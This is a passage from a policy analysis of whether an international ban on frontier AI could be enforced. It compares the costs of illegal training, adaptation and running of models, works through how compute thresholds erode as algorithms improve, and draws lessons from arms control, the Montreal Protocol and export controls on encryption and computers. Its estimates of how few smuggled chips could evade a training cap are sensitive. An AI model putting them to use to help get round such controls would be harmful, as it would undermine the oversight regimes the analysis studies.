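| Train a frontier model | 10²⁶ | 10,000 chips for nearly ten months, or 100,000 for one | About $140 million |
| Adapt a very large open-weight model | At most 1.7 × 10²¹ | Tens or hundreds of chips for a day or less | About $2,300 |
| Run that model | Depends on use | About 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, fewer if newer | About $36 an hour |

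The training cost covers only the final run. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a great deal. Many of the largest models of 2026 also probably took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

**Training** AI illegally would be a poor business. With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty worth $10 million, the developer would need to earn $290 million to break even. It could not sell openly to law-abiding companies, which provide most of today's AI developers' income. An investor with that much money would probably put it elsewhere, so the most likely sponsor of a large secret training run is a government. Howard's volunteers would not need to rent chips, but thousands of people would have to know about the project, and any of them could report it.

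Adapting a model costs about $2,300 in computing. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent and the penalty is again $10 million, the developer needs to earn about $103,000 to break even on average. The threat of punishment is therefore almost the only deterrent, and it works badly on people who don't expect to be caught or don't care.

Adapting a model can also make it much more capable. According to a survey of the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, individual improvements made after the main training run have usually been worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A regulator who judges an open-weight model by what it can do at release may therefore underestimate what it could do after adaptation.

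**Running** a released model is the hardest activity to prevent. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and describes verifying that every copy has been deleted as an unsolved problem. Released models can already help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

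### How good the available models are

How much an illegal developer could do on the first day of a ban depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured a four-month gap for 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, it found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which matter more for crime.

Tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests, which developers can prepare for, and private ones, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly during private testing. If the correction is right, the four-month gap could be nearly eight months.

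Either figure is small compared with the length of most proposed bans. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that have made Anthropic so much money. Smaller models lag further behind, but Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

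A ban would freeze this stock of models as well as the frontier. If companies could still offer their existing closed models, law-abiding users would start with somewhat better AI than outlaws, contrary to the slogan that only outlaws would have AI. That advantage would shrink if outlaws kept improving their models while everyone else obeyed the rules.

### How a compute threshold erodes

Most designs for a ban set a threshold in FLOP because compute is easier to measure than danger. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor *r* each year, a model that first took *C* FLOP to train takes *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. If *r* is 3, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. If *r* is 6, it takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴. A threshold left at 10²⁵ would barely cover that model in the first case and would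 not cover it in the second.

Researchers disagree widely about *r*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six. Epoch AI lists a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that found a factor of three, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 64, and gives six as the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The survey's best guess is ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced *The Closing Window*, is at the high end. Its two main calculations give 16 and about 60, and its overall estimate is 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end, finding only 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed.

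The last column below shows how long it would be before 100 H100 chips, a number small enough for smugglers to supply, could train the model within a year. On the assumptions above, 100 of these chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | FLOP needed after two years | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 |
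| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's higher calculation | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 |

If the higher figures held throughout a ban, a small group would be able to develop a frontier model after one or two years. Better chips would shorten that time further.

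### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread is noise. A common method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with ever less compute, and fit a line through them. There are few such models, and developers often don't publish how much compute they used. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold improvement.

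MIRI's estimate uses this method. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. The author removed them and got 16× and 44× per year. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method unreliable. They then forecast how much the compute needed to match one particular DeepSeek model would fall in a year. The author expected a 20-fold drop and the critic about 13-fold, both far above the older figure of 3× per year.

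The studies also measure different things. MIRI looks at how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability by any means, including distillation. Other studies estimate how far improved methods advance the frontier. An illegal developer trying to reproduce the last legal models would benefit from MIRI's faster rate. Epoch AI cites an early example of distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. But distillation could not take an illegal developer much beyond the best model available to copy, and progress after that would be slower.

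Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give another reason to think that small developers gain less. Earlier work had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and could account for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. They attribute most of the difference to two innovations that help more as models get larger: the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

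This is less reassuring than it looks, because the 22,000-fold gain applies to training runs of around 10²³ FLOP, which eight H100s could complete in a year on the assumptions above. An illegal developer with that little hardware could therefore train at a scale the study treats as large. The study's experiments also stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so its result at 10²³ is extrapolated from runs about 100,000 times smaller.

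### Whether efficiency gains would continue under a ban

All these rates come from years when a rich industry was trying to improve AI. A ban would shut down much of that work, and illegal developers would continue it with less money and fewer people. Progress under a ban would therefore be slower than the present trend implies.

How much a ban would slow the gains depends on where they come from. If most come from using a few innovations at ever larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, they should slow sharply when training runs stop growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a cap would be an abrupt change. Epoch AI's survey suggests that better training data may account for most of the gains. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, which a small illegal developer could not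 afford, but it could still use data that companies have already published or leaked.

Other gains need little money or hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half could have been developed on eight H100 GPUs, and a quarter needed a negligible number of operations. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that some advances do not depend on compute, so even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress in language models.

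The count of 36 probably understates how much computation research takes. It includes published experiments but leaves out failed attempts and many of the later tests that showed whether an idea worked in large models. The operations used per innovation also rose about 2.5-fold a year, perhaps because the ideas that needed the least computation came first. Scarcity could reduce the computation needed, though, since researchers with few chips will look for ideas that need only a few.

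This is why *The Closing Window* argues that a restriction lasting more than a few months would need to limit research as well as training. Checking that a state has no secret research programme could be about as hard as inspecting its hardware, but such a programme would be hard to staff because relatively few people can advance the frontier. An illegal developer with a model that could do the research itself would need chips but not experts, so a ban would be much easier to enforce if it were adopted before anyone released such a model.

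If a ban cut the yearly efficiency gain from tenfold to twofold, the wait before 100 chips could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model would rise from 1.9 years to 6.3. A government could use the extra years to lower the threshold and search for smaller clusters. But the delay wouldn't help if a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model were already in circulation, because an outlaw could use that model without training anything.

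## Which technologies have been restricted successfully, and why

Countries have agreed to limit battleships, nuclear missiles and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they have never agreed to limit cyber weapons. People could have objected to any of these limits on the grounds that someone would violate it, and in several cases someone did. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that much of the difference arises because some technologies are much harder to inspect than others.

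### Telling uses apart without giving away secrets

Almost every technology is dual use (it has both civilian and military uses), so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. Vaynman and Volpe instead explain these failures by two other properties of a technology.

**Distinguishability** is how easily an inspector can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. It depends on whether the two uses look different, whether people develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship by its armour and heavy guns, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors have to look more closely when two uses are harder to tell apart.

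**Integration** is how deeply a technology is built into the civilian economy and the armed forces. The more integrated the technology, the more secrets an inspection exposes. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns about little besides the nuclear programme, but one who checks that a drone factory makes no armed drones may also learn how the country's other drones work, how its companies build them and which factories to bomb in a war.

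Agreement should be hardest when both problems are present, because states then need intrusive inspections but find them too risky to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They measure integration by how many uses a technology has and how cheap it is, two features they take from the economics of general-purpose technologies. Any general-purpose technology will therefore score high on integration, so the prospects for an agreement to restrict it depend mostly on distinguishability.

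To test the theory, they listed the technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They found 24, and split those that changed over time into periods, which made 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on both properties, then looked at whether states reached an agreement, what monitoring it included and what had worried the negotiators. Counting the episodes in Vaynman and Volpe's results gives this picture:

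| | Few uses | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Agreement in 2 of 2 episodes (long-range rockets from 1970, early space technology) | Agreement in 16 of 16 (warships, aircraft and artillery, for example), though victors imposed 3 of them on defeated countries |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement in 3 of 6 (nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons) | Agreement in 1 of 5 (biological weapons after 1953, without inspections) |

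Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. States reached some agreement in all 16 episodes where the only problem was high integration, and in half of those where the only problem was low distinguishability. Vaynman and Volpe had expected modest prospects in both groups. Distinguishability therefore seems to matter more, although many of the 16 agreements were narrow, and some only capped the number of guns or tanks in a border zone.

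Space technology moved from the group that is easiest to restrict to the group that is hardest. In the 1960s, American intelligence thought it could spot a Soviet bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, but all three failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could reveal too much.

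The results have some weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe count an agreement even if a party later broke it, and they treat motor vehicles as strong support for the theory although they record no attempt to limit them. They also decided where one period ended and the next began, which matters for long-range rockets. They classed military missiles and space rockets as hard to tell apart until 1970, when talks had failed, and as easy to tell apart afterwards, when talks succeeded. They do have independent evidence for the change. Soviet military missiles had moved into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and still used well-known launch sites, and an American intelligence report of 1971 described the differences.

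They say better spy satellites had little to do with this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) instead cites the missile talks of the 1970s as a case where better surveillance made a deal possible. Both explanations could be partly true. But if surveillance mattered a great deal, better monitoring tools might also move other technologies out of the dead zone.

In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change within a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create uncertainty that makes rivals willing to sign agreements.

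### How much inspection a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because inspectors see too much. A visit to check a base for banned missiles can also show an enemy how to attack the base. In their view, the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could always prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the other state detects it with probability τ. Trying costs *k*, *G* is the advantage of being armed over being caught and punished, and *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for the future, the first state complies if

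[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose by cheating, since the reward stops once the cheating succeeds or is discovered. The right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. Detection then has to work at least 33 per cent of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, detection has to work at least 88 per cent of the time. If instead the prize *G* rises to 80, it has to work at least 67 per cent of the time. Technologies that a cheat can develop quickly, or that would give it a large advantage, therefore need much closer monitoring.

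Inspections improve detection, but the watching state also learns things it could use in a war. Beyond some level of openness, that state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If that happened once detection reached 60 per cent, only the first of the three deals in the example would be possible. According to Coe and Vaynman, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value.

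Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count from outside the shipyard. Limits on all major weapons would have required inspections. Britain resisted these because they might have exposed its weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany.

Detecting violations achieves little if nobody acts on them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents stop. The case of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly supports this. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019.

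### Treaties that make compliance pay

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) says that a climate treaty has to get countries to join, get members to comply and demand enough to solve the problem. Doing only one or two of these is easy. Nearly every country joined the UN's climate convention, and every member complied, because the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions.

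The Kyoto Protocol required small cuts in emissions. The United States stayed out, partly because it feared that polluting industries would move to countries without limits. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above its target.

Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO panels ruled against them. WTO rules then allowed the European Union (EU) to retaliate, so it prepared tariffs on products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to take effect. The threat was credible because the EU had a reason to carry it out, and the United States had too much to lose by leaving the WTO.

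Economists call a treaty *self-enforcing* if each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. Suppose complying costs a country 10 and brings it benefits worth 3, so it gains 7 by staying out. If every member refuses to trade certain goods with outsiders, and each refusal costs an outsider 1, a country does better by joining once there are more than seven members. The first few countries need another reason to join, but after that the treaty can grow without anyone forcing countries to sign.

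Treaties have poor prospects without penalties for countries that stay out or leave. No one can force a country to join a treaty or stop it from leaving, so each country is tempted to let the others make the sacrifices. In Barrett's model in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, a treaty keeps many members only when cooperation achieves little more than countries would achieve separately.

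### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, but lets them enrich uranium and run reactors if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states tolerated these inspections because nuclear technology has few uses. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology. The officials also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

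Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Five had them before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and three (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined it. North Korea is the only country that joined, cheated and built a bomb. Inspectors became suspicious in 1992, when their samples did not match the amount of plutonium North Korea had declared. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Its leaders gained some protection against invasion, but the country came under severe sanctions as a result. This is the clearest case of a treaty member gaining a lasting advantage by violating it, but the advantage was mainly defensive, and most other members kept their promises.

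Iraq also joined the treaty, but it came very close to building a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991, and American intelligence did not realise how close. After the war, it hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq never got the bomb, and it suffered sanctions and air strikes.

According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow the government. American intelligence had almost no direct evidence of continuing programmes, but Iraq had hidden its activities so well before that the lack of evidence was not reassuring, and the United States invaded in 2003. Poor transparency can therefore harm a country that complies,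 as well as protect one that doesn't.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. According to Vaynman and Volpe, this is mainly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors and because effective inspections would have required access to laboratories and companies across the world. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons because it saw little military use for them, and it assumed the Soviets had little reason to cheat.

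The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

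The Soviet Union seems to have gained little. It never used these weapons in a major war, and weapons that an enemy does not know about cannot deter it. But it faced almost no penalty for two decades of cheating. In 1992 Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits stopped within a few years and Russia's military laboratories stayed closed to foreigners.

Like AI, chemicals are used throughout the civilian economy, and civilian and military chemical plants are hard to tell apart. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, has intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was mature, had fewer valuable secrets and was used to government inspectors. The convention also lets a country lock away documents or cover sensitive equipment before a visit. Biotechnology companies had far more secrets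 to protect and fought inspections. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that efforts to add verification to the biological convention failed partly because of ordinary political disputes, such as those over export controls.

The comparison weakens the idea that a technology's two scores determine whether it can be restricted, since governments can sometimes design inspections that an industry will accept. But inspections do not guarantee compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again.

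### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. Its members may not trade these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Richer members help poorer ones pay to comply, and the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* recommends copying this provision in climate treaties.

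India shows how the combination worked. It had planned to make and use more CFCs and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members were offering to help pay for the phase-out.

The Montreal Protocol required all its members to stop making CFCs for ordinary uses by 2010. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of one CFC, CFC-11, in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced about 7,000 tonnes of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group,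 contacted Chinese foam makers, and many said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

Factories in eastern China saved money for several years by using CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol had banned. China's government then stepped up inspections and closed illegal production sites, and by 2019 CFC-11 emissions from the region had fallen back to about their level before 2013. The violations probably delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly.

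Monitoring CFC-11 involves little trade-off between transparency and security. The chemical has no natural source and stays in the air for decades, so scientists could detect the violation from another country without entering a factory or learning anyone's secrets. They still took about five years to report it, and they could not trace all of the extra emissions because the monitoring stations do not cover the whole world.

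### Heritable human gene editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their children could inherit the changes. Chinese regulations already prohibited such editing but carried no clear criminal penalty. After a journalist found the trial in a public register, the scientist announced the births himself because he expected scientific recognition.

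The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first births from gene-edited embryos in 2018, lost his university post, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos, but he did not go ahead after the health ministry called it premature. No other scientist announced such a birth in the years that followed.

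An ambitious scientist has much less to gain if he has to keep his work secret. This helps enforce bans on work done for recognition, but it hardly affects a company that can sell the product or an army that can use it. The medical benefits of editing embryos were also small. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, and couples at risk of most inherited diseases can have their embryos tested instead. American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025, so demand may grow and put more pressure on the ban.

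### Rules or low demand

A rule has worked only if people would have used the technology more without it. The CFC-11 episode is strong evidence that the rule against that chemical worked, because foam makers used it when they thought they wouldn't be caught and largely stopped when the government cracked down.

The effect of the original CFC phase-out is less certain. Some economists argue that countries agreed only to cuts they would have made anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compares estimated CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concludes that the Montreal Protocol made a difference. But manufacturers were also developing substitutes, and a product is much easier to ban when customers can buy something similar.

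Low demand explains restraint on biological weapons better than the treaty does. The United States gave them up in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, while the Soviet Union wanted them and built them despite signing it. Many governments gave up their nuclear weapons programmes for a mixture of reasons, including cost, protection by an ally and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

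Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered dozens of examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network, Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for technologies that people avoided despite strong incentives to pursue them. Its examples include reflecting sunlight to cool the planet and infecting volunteers to test vaccines.

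These examples show that people don't always build whatever is useful and possible, but the reasons differ widely. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous, so they needed no ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. These cases are weak evidence of what a law could achieve against a technology that people badly want.

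The main weakness of both collections is that they were compiled by looking for cases of restraint, so they cannot show how common restraint is. If people held back from 50 out of 60 tempting technologies, restraint would be normal, but if it was 50 out of 5,000, it would be rare. Maas points out that people forget technologies nobody built, which is a reason to expect more cases of restraint, but the total number of tempting technologies is still unknown. Vaynman and Volpe's method is better in this respect because they included failures as well as successes.

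Maas also accepts that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned technologies needed years of work before they could make any money, and others were each controlled by a single institution. AI companies earn money from each new model, and many of them compete.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian AI systems look alike unless inspectors can examine their inner workings. States will be reluctant to allow that, because the same methods support many of their other weapons and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components and computers from their main test because these are not weapons, but also rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as highly integrated, with military and civilian versions that are hard to tell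 apart.

Daley thinks the computing used to train frontier AI falls between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster with thousands of advanced chips is hard to hide because it is a large industrial site that needs a great deal of power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading company trains its models.

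Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an inspector can tell military uses from civilian ones, but governments can write rules that do not depend on the answer, and most proposed limits on AI training are of this kind. A cap on the size of training runs would apply to a drug company and an army alike, so an inspector would need to know how much computation went into a model but not what the model was for. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s similarly capped the tonnage of warships, which was easier to judge than how a navy meant to use them.

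A cap on training would still require some access, because a cluster that trains a model can look much like one that answers customers' questions, and its operators can switch it from one use to the other by changing the software. A limit on the total number of chips at a site would avoid most of this problem and be the easiest rule to check, but it would also do the most economic damage because it would restrict harmless uses too.

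Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons needs less intrusive inspections than a ban on turning that material into weapons. Producing the material takes large plants and a long time, whereas a state could quickly turn it into a weapon at any of many military bases. Training a frontier model is more like producing the material, and adapting or running a released model is more like turning it into a weapon. This favours controls on training, at least while training needs a large cluster, but the advantage shrinks as the computing needed falls.

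AI also looks hard to restrict in Coe and Vaynman's model because a secret project might succeed quickly and the prize might be enormous. Both would require better detection, as in the example above. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting monopoly from being first would have little reason to accept monitoring. Secretive governments also have more to lose from inspections, although American companies probably have the most valuable AI secrets.

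The historical agreements could survive some cheating. Several years of illegal CFC-11 production did limited damage, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty outlasted North Korea's departure. A ban on superintelligence could tolerate less if one successful secret project could cause a catastrophe. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, where inspection is impossible, states could agree on how to behave instead of on what to build. They admit that others could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Such a delay may be tolerable for cyberattacks, but a late response would be of little use against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

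## What controls on encryption, computers and chips achieved

Vaynman and Volpe left computers out of their main test, but the United States has restricted exports of powerful computers since the Cold War and of AI chips since 2022. It also restricted exports of encryption in the 1990s. These controls restricted foreign buyers without limiting what American companies could build. They are still the best evidence of how well a government can keep computing technology from people who want it.

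An export control can deny a country a product for as long as the control lasts, or only delay the country until it finds another supplier, learns to make the product itself, or can use ordinary products that have become as good. A delay can still be useful, but its value depends on what the country does in the meantime.

### Encryption for export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 13 days, but it would need about 2,300 years for 56-bit keys and about 10²⁵ years for 128-bit keys.

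Until the end of 1996, the American government classed most strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), companies could generally export products with 40-bit keys under the Commerce Department's more lenient rules, whatever cipher the products used. American software companies therefore often sold a strong version at home and a 40-bit version abroad.

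The limit let American intelligence agencies read messages encrypted with exported products, but as computers got faster, other people could read them too. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in eight days using idle computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

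The limit did little to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to get it. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. American programs also spread abroad, as PGP did soon after Phil Zimmermann gave it away in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case.

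But most people used whatever came with their browser, so the limit probably delayed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users abroad. It weakened the security of people who bought ordinary products and barely affected the people American agencies most wanted to watch, who could install something better. Opponents of an AI ban predict a similar result.

### The Clipper chip and the retreat

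The government also wanted access to encrypted conversations at home. In 1993 the Clinton administration began promoting the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for telephones. The chip encrypted calls, but two government agencies would each hold half of a key to it so that police with legal authority could listen. Telephone makers did not have to use the chip, and few did. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access and still encrypt their calls. Foreign buyers had little reason to choose a phone whose keys were held by the US government when they could buy one without that feature.

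*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the government relaxed its export controls in stages during these "Crypto Wars". From the end of 1996 it let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way of recovering keys, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export consumer products with keys of any length after a single review. It issued the rule in January 2000, though exports to a few embargoed countries stayed illegal. By then the administration had also stopped pushing for controls on encryption at home, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Technology's Stories).

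*A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding factor was industry's claim that government-held keys would hold back the growth of American technology companies abroad. The 805 foreign encryption products made this claim believable. In May 1999, a federal appeals court also ruled that the export rules on source code violated free speech. American exporters lost sales to foreign competitors while the controls lasted.

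The export rules were meant to weaken foreigners' security, but they were still making Americans less secure 15 years after the government abandoned them. Web servers went on accepting the weak export ciphers so that old browsers could connect. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker force a modern connection back to export-grade encryption and break it. FREAK affected more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates, including the NSA's. Breaking one of the old export keys cost about $100 in rented computing.

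### Thresholds for powerful computers

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Soviet Union responded partly by copying Western technology. IBM announced its System/360 mainframe in 1964, and Soviet-bloc factories began making copies in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling a successor. The controls were only one reason for this delay, since Soviet industry had many other problems.

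After the Cold War, the United States sorted countries into tiers and required exporters to get a licence to sell computers above a certain performance level to third-tier countries, which included China, Russia and India. It measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO's *Export Controls*, a report by the audit office of Congress, points out that a higher figure meant more raw speed but not necessarily better performance on a given task.

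Officials relied heavily on a 1995 Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart to choose the threshold. The study looked for the performance of computers so small, cheap and common that no government could control them, and for the performance that important military work required. A threshold makes sense only between these two levels, because governments could not enforce a lower one, and a higher one would leave computers powerful enough for the military work uncontrolled.

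The threshold rose as common computers became faster. In 1998 the threshold for third-tier countries was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. GAO records that President Clinton set it at 28,000 in August 2000. It rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. From August 2000 to January 2002 it increased nearly sevenfold, doubling about every six months. Individual chips were improving no more than a third as fast.

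Part of the explanation is that manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine. IT World Canada's *GAO* reports that the Bush administration expected machines with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to flood the market in early 2002. The administration also provided evidence that countries could link many small computers into a cluster as powerful as a supercomputer.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) accepts the point about clusters but criticizes the government for not examining what armed forces could do with computers at the new thresholds. The government's worry about foreign competition also had little basis at first. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony, based on a 1998 report, says that American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in third-tier countries, and that these countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere.

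Itanium then sold far worse than Intel had expected, but the administration was right about clusters. In 2010 China's Tianhe-1A, built from thousands of commercially available Intel and Nvidia chips, became the fastest computer in the world. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade a later Chinese supercomputer. A year later a Chinese machine with Chinese processors became the world's fastest. Its designers must have started work before 2015, so the restriction cannot have caused the project, but it made clear that China needed its own processors.

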